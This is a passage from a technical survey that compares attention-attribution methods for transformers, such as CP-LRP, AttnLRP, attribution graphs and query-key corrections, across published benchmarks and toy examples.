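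Normalisation self-repair, the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found when they removed attention heads, is thus only one possible outcome. When a vector loses an entry that dominates its length, the change in the divisor can cause much of the harm. An attribution method that froze $r$ but predicted everything after the normalisation perfectly would still underestimate the importance of the deleted entries in the smaller model and overestimate it in the larger one.

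## Experiments on keeping or cutting the attention scores

Methods that freeze $\sigma$ can still treat the attention scores differently. CP-LRP cuts them, while AttnLRP keeps them in rescaled form. Several studies have compared the two methods on trained models, with $\sigma$ frozen in both, and found conflicting results about which is better.

Achtibat and colleagues ran the first such comparison when they introduced AttnLRP in 2024. They tested the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 as well as vision transformers, and reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than the existing methods, including CP-LRP. In one test, they set input embeddings to zero one at a time and recorded the output, once starting with the most relevant token and once with the least relevant. The area between the two curves, here called the deletion gap, is large when the method ranks the tokens well.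 Later comparisons with other models and tests have favoured AttnLRP less consistently.

### Subject-verb agreement

Arras and colleagues took the 29,000 sentences for their agreement test from real texts. They used an automatic parser to locate the subject of each verb and discarded invalid and trivial cases. They scored the methods only on sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject (1 if it always ranks first).

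| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Gradient × Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
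| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP beats CP-LRP on BERT and Llama but does worse on GPT-2. The order is the same for both sizes of each family, and with the pointing game or relevance mass accuracy as the metric instead. With this many sentences, sampling error cannot account for the differences. Arras and colleagues could not explain the pattern, since the three families are built from largely similar components.

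On GPT-2, the two methods that cut the scores, ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP, take the top two places. On Llama, both fall well behind AttnLRP. A clue to the reason is that CP-LRP often ranks the subject second on Llama-3.2 1B. The subject is among the top two tokens in 69 per cent of sentences, but the subject's mean reciprocal rank is only 0.533. Since a first place counts 1 and a second place ½, the subject came first in at most 38 per cent of sentences and second in at least 31 per cent. With AttnLRP, it came first in at least 66 per cent.

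Some other token must therefore regularly outrank the subject under CP-LRP. A likely candidate is the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which often serves as an attention sink. In sample heatmaps for this model, Arras and colleagues saw that ALTI-Logit assigned high relevance to that token, while AttnLRP concentrated relevance on the subject. If CP-LRP behaves like ALTI-Logit here, part of AttnLRP's lead on Llama comes from a single token that an analyst could leave out of the ranking.

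The gradient norm keeps every path, including the one through $\sigma$. It has the best reciprocal rank on BERT-base, but it is close to chance on Llama-3.2 1B and slightly below chance on the 3B model. Embedding length may contribute to the poor Llama results, because a normalisation layer passes longer gradients back to shorter vectors. But GPT-2 also normalises the input of each block, and the gradient norm does clearly better than chance on GPT-2, so length cannot be the whole reason.

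Annotation errors can affect scores more than the choice between the two LRP variants does. ALTI-Logit was tested on an earlier version of this benchmark, which always marked the first subject in the sentence as the evidence, even when that subject belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ by 0.07 on the same model.

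### Leave-one-out and deletion on BERT

You et al. compared the methods on two BERT-base classifiers, one for sentences from film reviews (SST) and one for full reviews (IMDB). They used the attention mask to hide one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these leave-one-out effects with the attributions. They also measured the deletion gap, removing single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB.

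| Source of the scores | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The deletion gaps for SST and IMDB should not be compared because they come from different classifiers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) warn in *Normalized AOPC* that comparing areas of this kind across models is misleading.

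CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP on SST, but hardly any better on IMDB. You and colleagues suggest this is because tokens in longer texts are more strongly correlated. On deletion-based measures for SST, AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens whose removal hurts most (an area of 0.05 against 0.22, where lower is better), but CP-LRP is better at finding the ones that hardly matter (1.00 against 0.88, where higher is better). On IMDB, CP-LRP is ahead on the most relevant tokens and level on the least relevant. You and colleagues write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on these measures, which is true only for the most relevant tokens on SST.

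In the last row of the table, ranking tokens by their actual leave-one-out effects gives a smaller deletion gap than either LRP method does. On IMDB, the gap is less than half as large. Leave-one-out misses the joint effects of tokens, and a review contains many words that could each support the same verdict. A method can therefore predict the effects of single removals poorly and still produce a better order for removing many tokens.

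The correlations have the same weakness as those for handwritten digits, because You and colleagues again scaled every map to sum to 1. AttnLRP's total includes covariance terms from the attention scores and CP-LRP's does not, so the scaling may flip the signs of one method's maps more often than the other's. Correlations computed without the scaling would show how much of the difference on SST comes from the scaling.

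To find out which layers are responsible, You and colleagues used CP-LRP's attention rule in some layers and AttnLRP's in the rest.

| Layers with the scores cut | SST: correlation | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
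| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, cutting the scores in the upper half of the network produces the whole gain in correlation. When the scores are cut in one layer at a time, layer 10 has the largest effect, raising the correlation to 0.32, and layer 12 has none. You and colleagues conclude that propagating relevance through the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers. They note that attention is flatter in several of these layers, and argue that the slope of the softmax then poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

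The IMDB results do not support this conclusion for leave-one-out. The correlation peaks at 0.30 when the scores are cut in roughly the first seven to nine layers, and cutting them only in the last two layers lowers it to 0.20. Yet cutting them in those two layers accounts for most of the improvement in the deletion gap. So on IMDB, cutting the late scores makes the attributions worse at predicting the effect of removing a single token but better at ordering tokens for cumulative removal.

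The deletion gaps on SST are harder to interpret. Keeping the scores in layer 1 and cutting them everywhere else gives 0.98, better than either complete method, but cutting them in layer 1 as well lowers the gap to 0.79. The results have no error estimates, so it is unclear whether the scores in layer 1 are unusually informative or the measure is noisy.

### Next-word prediction in GPT-2

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) measured the deletion gap for GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of 8 to 45 tokens, chosen so that the model confidently predicted a content word. Like Achtibat and colleagues, they set embeddings to zero cumulatively, but recorded the predicted word's probability instead of its logit.

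| Method | Deletion gap | Sentences with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

AttnLRP performs better than CP-LRP here, on the same model where CP-LRP did better in the subject-verb test. UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' method, also freezes $\sigma$ and assigns credit to the keys and queries. It splits a head's credit equally among the queries, keys and values, without using the derivative of the softmax. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, UNPACK therefore still assigns credit to the query, while AttnLRP would assign almost none.

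Information Flow Routes, an older method that traces how much each vector contributes to later ones, nearly ties with UNPACK on this test. The scores it gives tokens are never negative and do not depend on which word is being explained. A ranking can evidently do well by finding the tokens that matter to the model's computation in general, without separating the evidence for one word from the evidence for another. A good result on this test therefore does not establish that crediting the attention scores is what makes a method do well.

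The choice of output mattered much more than the attention rule. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, and LRP distributes whatever number it starts from. When Chen and colleagues started from the raw logit, the attributions summed to a negative number in 99.5 per cent of cases and the heatmaps were inverted. AttnLRP then had a positive deletion gap on only 6 per cent of sentences. Subtracting the average logit across the vocabulary, which does not change any probability, raised this to the 99 per cent in the table.

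They also examined a case in which the score path has a known function. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Alice". Earlier research found that some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, and others use this information to change the queries of the heads that copy names, so that those heads attend less to "Bob". The second "Bob" therefore makes the model less likely to output "Bob" again through its effect on attention scores.

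To measure whether an attribution method picks this up, Chen and colleagues explained the logit of the repeated name minus that of the correct one. Let $r$ be the credit that the second mention receives, as a percentage of all positive credit. In control prompts without any repetition, let $c$ be the credit that the name in the same position receives for predicting itself, and $b$ its credit for predicting an unrelated name. The suppression score is

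$$E = \frac{c - r}{c - b},$$

which is 0 if repetition makes no difference and 1 if it removes all the credit due to copying.

| Method | No repetition, same name ($c$) | Repeated name ($r$) | No repetition, unrelated name ($b$) | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 26.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | 2.1 | −4.3 | 0.89 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 1.09 |

CP-LRP detects much of the suppression even though it ignores queries and keys. The heads attend less to the repeated name and so copy less from it, and the value path uses these lower weights. However, CP-LRP cannot give the second "Bob" negative credit for lowering them. AttnLRP can, which may be why its score is higher. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct value of $E$, so a higher value does not prove that a method is better.

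### Cells and images

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) uses the deletion test to choose the attention rule. The three models tested take the gene activity of a single cell as input. Two are adapted language models that receive the cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. The third, scGPT, combines each gene's name with its measured activity. A linear classifier on top predicts the cell type, and the table gives the deletion gap for the classifier's logit.

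| Model | CP-LRP's attention rule | AttnLRP | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell2Sentence, from Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | −0.600 |
| Cell2Sentence, from Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | −0.121 |
| scGPT, trained on blood cells | 4.948 | 5.140 | 0.268 |

AttnLRP's rule is 7 per cent ahead on the first model and 4 per cent ahead on the third, while CP-LRP's is 15 per cent ahead on the second. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the higher-scoring rule for each architecture. Both rules are far ahead of Gradient × Input, so on these models keeping or cutting the attention scores matters much less than using LRP.

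In another experiment, they attached a two-layer transformer called STATE to scGPT and trained the combination to predict how cells respond when a gene is altered. Replacing AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's inside STATE barely changed the ranking of genes. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.999 or 0.946, depending on which cells' relevance they counted. The change affected only STATE's two attention layers, since scGPT's twelve kept the same rule in both versions.

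In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how much relevance each rule conserves in image classifiers. AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, and CP-LRP's rule retained 0.82. But on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the softmax rule was better at locating the object in the picture. They chose CP-LRP's rule for their own method, also called HiLRP, despite its weaker localisation, because they wanted attributions that divide up the logit.

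Their benchmark also reports how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. On ViT-B, AttnLRP scored 0.78 and HiLRP 0.70. On DeiT-B, which has essentially the same architecture but was trained differently, AttnLRP scored 0.84 and HiLRP 0.90. With 100 images per model, these are differences of eight images on ViT-B and six on DeiT-B. The objects are also mostly large and central, so a heatmap that always highlights the centre does well on this test. For models that merge patches between layers, HiLRP changes several other rules too, so its lead on those models is not evidence about attention.

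### Why the results conflict

The model family clearly affects the results of the subject-verb test, but it cannot be the only reason for the conflict, since CP-LRP does better on GPT-2 small in one study and AttnLRP does better on it in another. Gated feed-forward blocks don't explain the conflict either. Llama and Gemma2 both have them, yet AttnLRP does better on Llama and CP-LRP's rule does better on Gemma2.

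In the agreement test, a single noun determines the answer, so a method succeeds if it ranks that noun first. But in a film review the evidence is spread over many words, and much of the score depends on how the method orders the words in the middle and at the bottom of its ranking. The experiments also treat the first token differently. Chen and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-text token from ranking and removal because it is an attention sink, whereas on Llama this token may well have kept CP-LRP from ranking the right word first in many cases.

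How a study removes tokens may also favour one rule over the other. Take a single head with output $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. If the analyst masks token $j$, the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again, and the output falls by

$$o - \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1 - a_j} = \frac{a_j\,(v_j - o)}{1 - a_j}.$$

This expression contains only attention weights and values, so it leaves out how the key changes with the embedding. Setting the embedding to zero, however, changes the key and leaves the token in the softmax.

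The toy head with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ and $q = 1$ shows how this affects the comparison.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when masked | 1.762 | −0.238 | −0.135 |
| CP-LRP | 0.881 | −0.119 | −0.135 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | 1.031 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | −0.014 |

CP-LRP gives the two tokens the same relative importance as masking does, while AttnLRP comes closer to the effects of setting an embedding to zero. The exact match for CP-LRP depends on the symmetric values in this example, and the difference will be less clear in a deep network. Still, the published results tend to fit this pattern. CP-LRP did best when You and colleagues masked tokens on SST, and AttnLRP did better when Chen and colleagues set embeddings to zero in GPT-2. None of these studies compares both rules under both kinds of removal on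 the same model.

### The halved value path

Even if all the studies had agreed, they would not have shown whether keeping the attention scores helps, because AttnLRP differs from CP-LRP in two ways. It adds a path through the scores, and it halves the value path in every head. The halving favours content that reaches the output in few steps.

Suppose one word contributes 0.4 to a logit through a single head and another contributes 0.6 through two heads in succession. CP-LRP ranks the second word higher. Halving the value path at each head changes the contributions to 0.20 and 0.15, which ranks the first word higher without any contribution from the attention scores. If a verb's subject influences the logit through fewer heads than the surrounding words do, this halving alone could improve AttnLRP's results on the agreement test.

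When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, the softmax passes on almost no relevance, so any difference from CP-LRP comes from the halving.

You et al. acknowledge that the gap between the two methods comes from both the softmax rule and the split between weights and values, but they still call the softmax a major source of error. Their layer-by-layer results have the same ambiguity. Switching a layer to CP-LRP's rule removes its score path and also doubles the weight of everything its heads copy, so either change could explain the improvement from layers 7 to 12 on SST. In GIM's ablation, halving products made more difference than any other modification, which is another reason for caution.

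The ablations by Ali et al. and Mehri et al. avoid this confound because they keep the value path at full strength with or without the scores. With $\sigma$ frozen, cutting the scores improved the results in both, which is modest evidence against including the scores at full strength. This evidence does not apply directly to AttnLRP, which includes the scores only at reduced strength, and neither ablation used a large language model.

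A small change to the code would separate the two effects. With square brackets for detached quantities, replace each product of an attention weight and a value by

$$\alpha\,[a_{ij}]\,v_j + \beta\,a_{ij}\,[v_j] + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,[a_{ij} v_j].$$

The forward pass still computes $a_{ij}v_j$, but the gradient at the value is multiplied by $\alpha$ and the gradient at the attention weight by $\beta$. The product of query and key keeps AttnLRP's equal split throughout. This gives four methods:

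| | Scores cut ($\beta = 0$) | Scores kept ($\beta = \tfrac12$) |
|---|---|---|
| Full value path ($\alpha = 1$) | CP-LRP | not yet tested |
| Halved value path ($\alpha = \tfrac12$) | not yet tested | AttnLRP |

Comparing columns within a row measures the effect of keeping the scores, and comparing rows within a column measures the effect of halving the value path. If the version with a halved value path and no scores does as well as AttnLRP on Llama, the score path contributed nothing to AttnLRP's lead there. If the version with a full value path and the scores does better than both existing methods, AttnLRP's benefit comes from the scores, and halving the value path makes it perform worse.

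All four versions would have to treat $\sigma$, the activation functions and any gated blocks identically, and explain the same difference between two logits. The six models used by Arras and colleagues would be a good place to start because the existing results conflict. Running both masking and zeroing on the same sentences, and reporting the differences for each sentence with confidence intervals, would also show how much of the present disagreement comes from how studies remove tokens.

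## What an explanation misses when attention is held fixed

Holding the attention weights fixed shows what information a head copied, but not why it attended to the tokens it copied from. This is true regardless of which attention rule ranks tokens better in tests.

In the toy head with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, changing the query $q$ from 1 to −1 swaps the two attention weights and changes the output from 0.762 to −0.762. With fixed attention, the attributions for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $q$ are 0.881, −0.119 and 0 before the change, and 0.119, −0.881 and 0 after it. A reader could infer that the query matters by comparing the two explanations, but each one alone gives it zero attribution, even though it is the only input that changed.

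### Tokens that select and tokens that supply

Each source in the toy head serves as both a key and a value. When a model copies something from earlier in the text, different tokens often play these two roles. Suppose a text contains two labels, each followed by its content, and ends with a request for one label's content. The labels supply the keys 1 and −1, the contents supply the values 1 and −1, and the last token supplies the query 1. The output is again 0.762.

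| Token | Fixed attention | Gradient × Input | Fall in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label (key 1) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.299 |
| First content (value 1) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Second label (key −1) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.299 |
| Second content (value −1) | −0.119 | −0.119 | −0.119 |
| Request (query 1) | 0 | 0.420 | 0.762 |

When attention is held fixed, the attributions for the two contents exactly match the effect of setting them to zero. The labels and the request receive zero attribution, even though swapping the labels or reversing the request would reverse the output.

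In a real transformer, a lower layer first has to copy each label to the position of its content. Induction heads in language models rely on this step. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. For example, a model should continue "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier head copies the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where it becomes part of the key. The second "Aunt" supplies the query, and "Sally" supplies the value.

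Both occurrences of "Aunt" can still get some credit by other routes. The residual connection carries the second one to the final vector, where it may raise the logit of "Sally" directly or through a later feed-forward block. The vector at "Sally" contains some information from the first one, and the induction head may copy part of it along with the name. But this credit measures only what the content of "Aunt" adds to the logit and omits its effect on the attention weights. If the toy head's output had an extra direct term $0.1q$, the query would get a credit of 0.1. Reversing the query would then change the output by 1.724, of which the direct term accounts for only 0.2.

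### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Circuit tracing explains a prediction as a chain of intermediate steps inside the model, and it commonly holds attention fixed too. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a wider network that imitates a block's output using units called features, only a few of which are active on any token. Many features match a recognisable concept, and one in GPT-2 small responds mostly to Polish surnames. At a single position, a feature's contribution to a later feature is its activation times a fixed number that depends only on the learned weights. If an attention head carries the contribution to another position, Dunefsky and colleagues also multiply by the attention weight, which they treat as fixed.

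Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, extended this approach to draw attribution graphs. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

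where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to it. The backward pass for this derivative detaches the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. CP-LRP also detaches the attention weights and the denominators, but it passes relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. Here the transcoder features stand in for those blocks.

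The cuts make everything between two features linear. Apart from constants, the edges into a feature then add up exactly to its input, and one backward pass computes them all. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, get the same exact sums for FLUX.1, a text-to-image transformer. They freeze only the denominator in each LayerNorm, not the mean. A whole graph still takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one H100 processor, because each feature needs its own pass.

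Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not show how the attention patterns formed, which makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges running straight from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it does not show why the model picked that word. They also asked the model in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but omitted the step in which the model recognised 1945 as correct.

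The omission is harder to notice when the rest of a graph makes sense. In one successful case, a smaller model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

Their experiments could not have revealed the missing influence, because they also held the attention weights at their original values during these experiments. They suppressed features in the real model and checked whether other features responded as the graph predicted. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influences and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They point out that this test is almost certain to confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen, so it is a real test only of effects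 that pass through several features. Mazur and colleagues let attention respond when they changed features in FLUX.1. Interventions chosen from their graphs changed the finished images in ways that changing a single feature did not. This supports using the graphs to choose what to change, but it does not measure how much of the effect passed through attention.

### Attributing a score to pairs of features

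A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the attention scores. Suppose the vector at the receiving position is a sum of parts $u_a$ and the vector at the source position is a sum of parts $w_b$. The parts are features multiplied by their activations, plus a bias and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the attention score gives

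$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_a \sum_b u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, w_b,$$

with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part. The terms add up exactly to the score (if a normalisation comes first, its denominator has to be frozen). AttnLRP has to divide each product between query and key, and does so equally. Here the analyst can leave the product whole and report that two features together raised the score.

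The disadvantage is the number of pairs, which reaches 10,000 with a hundred active features on each side. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead look for a few low-dimensional parts of the space that queries and keys share. A query and key that align within one of these parts produce a high score.

An analyst also has to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues split every edge of an attribution graph into the contributions of individual heads. This is impractical if two features are many layers apart, because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore extract features at every layer, so that no edge runs through a chain of heads in successive layers, though several heads in the same layer can still carry parts of one edge.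 As a result, edges that pass through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear. The graph still describes copying with fixed weights, but the pairs explain the scores behind those weights, so an analyst gets more than one number per token.

For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copied the name had high scores both because "Sally" was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the keys of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. A fixed-attention explanation would have predicted no change, because the values stayed intact.

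In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to tokens with an active "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature from option B to another option, again only in the keys, changed which answer the model favoured. The feature's origin remained unclear because error nodes hid most of its inputs from other tokens.

The clearest case for explaining where heads attend is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. Much the same features of the word "banana" feed into both answers, and the differences between them do not explain why the answers differ. Different heads carry the features in each case. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads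 also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

These interventions are good evidence for the particular mechanisms, but they come from selected prompts in a single model, and there is no count of how often the method fails. To change the prediction in the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues had to edit roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many edits were enough, so they suspect that other heads compensate when some stop attending. Looking at one head at a time may therefore be misleading when many heads share a selection.

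Attention weights depend on the differences between scores, so explaining a score does not fully explain a weight. The toy head's scores of 1 and −1 produce the same weights as scores of 6 and 4. A pair of features that added 5 to both scores would top both lists without affecting the weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that attention depends on competition between positions, and that they still have to search for the important negative terms by hand. Subtracting the terms for a competing position would at least remove what the two scores share.

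### Recomputing the attention weights

The query-key correction in *AtP*, from 2024, recomputes the attention weights instead of differentiating the softmax. For a query $q'_i$ taken from a second prompt, it estimates the change in an output $f$ as

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_j \big(a_{ij}(q'_i) - a_{ij}(q_i)\big)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{ij}}.$$

When the toy head's query changes from 1 to −1, the attention weights change by −0.762 and +0.762. Multiplying these changes by the output's sensitivities to the weights, 1 and −1, and adding the products gives −1.524, the true change in the output. The ordinary gradient at the original query predicts −0.840, and holding attention fixed predicts no change.

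For keys, the correction replaces one key at a time and adds up the effects over all later positions that can attend to it. A naive version takes time proportional to the cube of the text length, but a more efficient one takes time proportional to the square. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested the correction on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many forward passes an analyst would need to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them one by one. In one pair of prompts, the model had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:", and the replacement activations came from the same prompt about Beijing. For the attention components of the largest model, most of the improvement over plain attribution patching came from the query-key correction,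 and the rest came from a separate remedy for positive and negative effects that cancel. For many of the queries and keys that the plain method had missed, replacement changed the attention weights a lot, as one would expect if saturation was the cause.

The correction requires a second prompt, and its result depends on which one the analyst chooses. If both prompts end with the same words, a query may hardly differ between them and get almost no credit, however important it is to the head. The correction also assigns credit to queries and keys inside the model, so an analyst has to trace a query further back to find out which words shaped it.

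### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation, the method that Jantsch and colleagues proposed in 2026, needs no second prompt and can score input tokens as well as components. It starts with the vector that turns the model's final state into the logit of the chosen word. It then carries this vector backwards through the layers, with the normalisation denominators frozen. At any point, the dot product of the carried vector with a token's embedding or a component's output is that item's score. In each head, the method mixes three paths,

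$$g_{\text{head}} = \mu_Q\, g_Q + \mu_K\, g_K + \mu_V\, g_V, \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1,$$

where $g_V$ treats the attention weights as fixed, and $g_Q$ and $g_K$ use the ordinary derivative of the softmax. The default gives ½ to the value path and ¼ each to the query and key paths. In gated feed-forward blocks, each branch gets ½. These are the same proportions as in AttnLRP, from which Jantsch and colleagues also took the softmax rule.

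Faithfulness was measured by setting the top-ranked tokens to zero, and separately by setting all the others to zero. Each test produced a curve of the correct word's probability as the number of top-ranked tokens increased. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 28.1 for recalling facts, 74.8 for answering questions about a paragraph and 30.2 for film reviews. The best competitor on each task scored 19.6, 72.4 and 11.9. These competitors were all simple readings of the attention weights, and Gradient × Input did much worse. On Llama-2-7B, however, average attention beat the method on film reviews, by 31.9 to 26.3. The comparison did not include AttnLRP or CP-LRP.

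Jantsch and colleagues ran an experiment that is more informative about fixed attention. They varied the value path's share and divided the rest equally between queries and keys. They scored the tokens of film reviews, and the heads and neurons involved in working out which of two people receives an object.

| Share of the value path, $\mu_V$ | Film reviews, tokens | Who receives the object, components |
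|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores only) | 6.8 | 54.1 |
| 0.2 | 26.7 | 60.5 |
| 0.5 (default) | 38.3 | 87.7 |
| 1 (fixed attention) | 28.4 | 29.1 |

Holding attention fixed lowers the default's score by about a quarter on reviews and by two thirds on the other task. On that second task, even the attention scores alone do better than the values alone. This fits the known mechanism, in which some heads change the queries of others. A method that holds attention fixed cannot attribute this effect to a head.

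We can't tell from this result whether AttnLRP's advantage comes from adding the scores or from halving the value path, because the shares sum to 1 and the two always change together. In another experiment, Jantsch and colleagues kept the value path at ½ and shifted the rest between keys and queries. This made little difference on film reviews, with 35.7 for keys only and 39.7 for queries only. For the components, keys only scored 91.8 and queries only 49.9. A run with the value path at ½ and no scores would have helped separate the two effects. Small differences may not be reliable, since each result comes from a single run, and the default's score for film reviews on the same model is 30.2 in the main comparison but 38.3 in the key-query experiment.

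Jantsch and colleagues also compared the method with activation patching, which replaces each component and reruns the model. Over all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation on the same two-person task was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads but 0.905 among those with a real effect, so the rankings differ mostly in how they order the roughly 900 heads with little effect.

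The attributions do not sum to the logit. The softmax rule absorbs about 2.3 per cent of the logit in each layer. Jantsch and colleagues call this a small proportion, but it adds up to nearly three quarters over 32 layers. The method also has the same weakness as the softmax derivative when one token gets nearly all the attention, as the credit for the toy head's query shows.

| Method | Credit for $q = 1$ | Credit for $q = 5$ |
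|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention | 0 | 0 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation, default | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| Query-key correction, with $q$ replaced by 0 | 0.762 | 0.9999 |

### When fixed attention is enough

The best argument for holding attention fixed is that it shows exactly how the contents the heads copied add up to this output. Adding the score path loses that exactness, and the extra derivative may be close to zero just when the selection is most decisive. The derivative can also add noise, and CP-LRP, which omits it, has beaten AttnLRP on several benchmarks. Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing attention as the first of two steps, the second being to explain the attention patterns.

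In practice, people often stop after the first step. When the task is to find something in a text, that step shows little more than the fact that the answer was there. Worse, a score of zero is ambiguous. The request in the five-token example gets zero although the output depends on it completely, and an irrelevant word would also get zero, so the two look the same in the heatmap.

To check whether this matters for a particular change to the input, an analyst can make the change and run the model twice, once normally and once with the attention weights held at their original values. If the outputs agree, fixed attention has lost nothing important for that change. In the five-token example, the two outputs are identical when one of the contents changes. When the request changes from 1 to −1, the normal run gives −0.762, but the run with fixed attention still gives 0.762.
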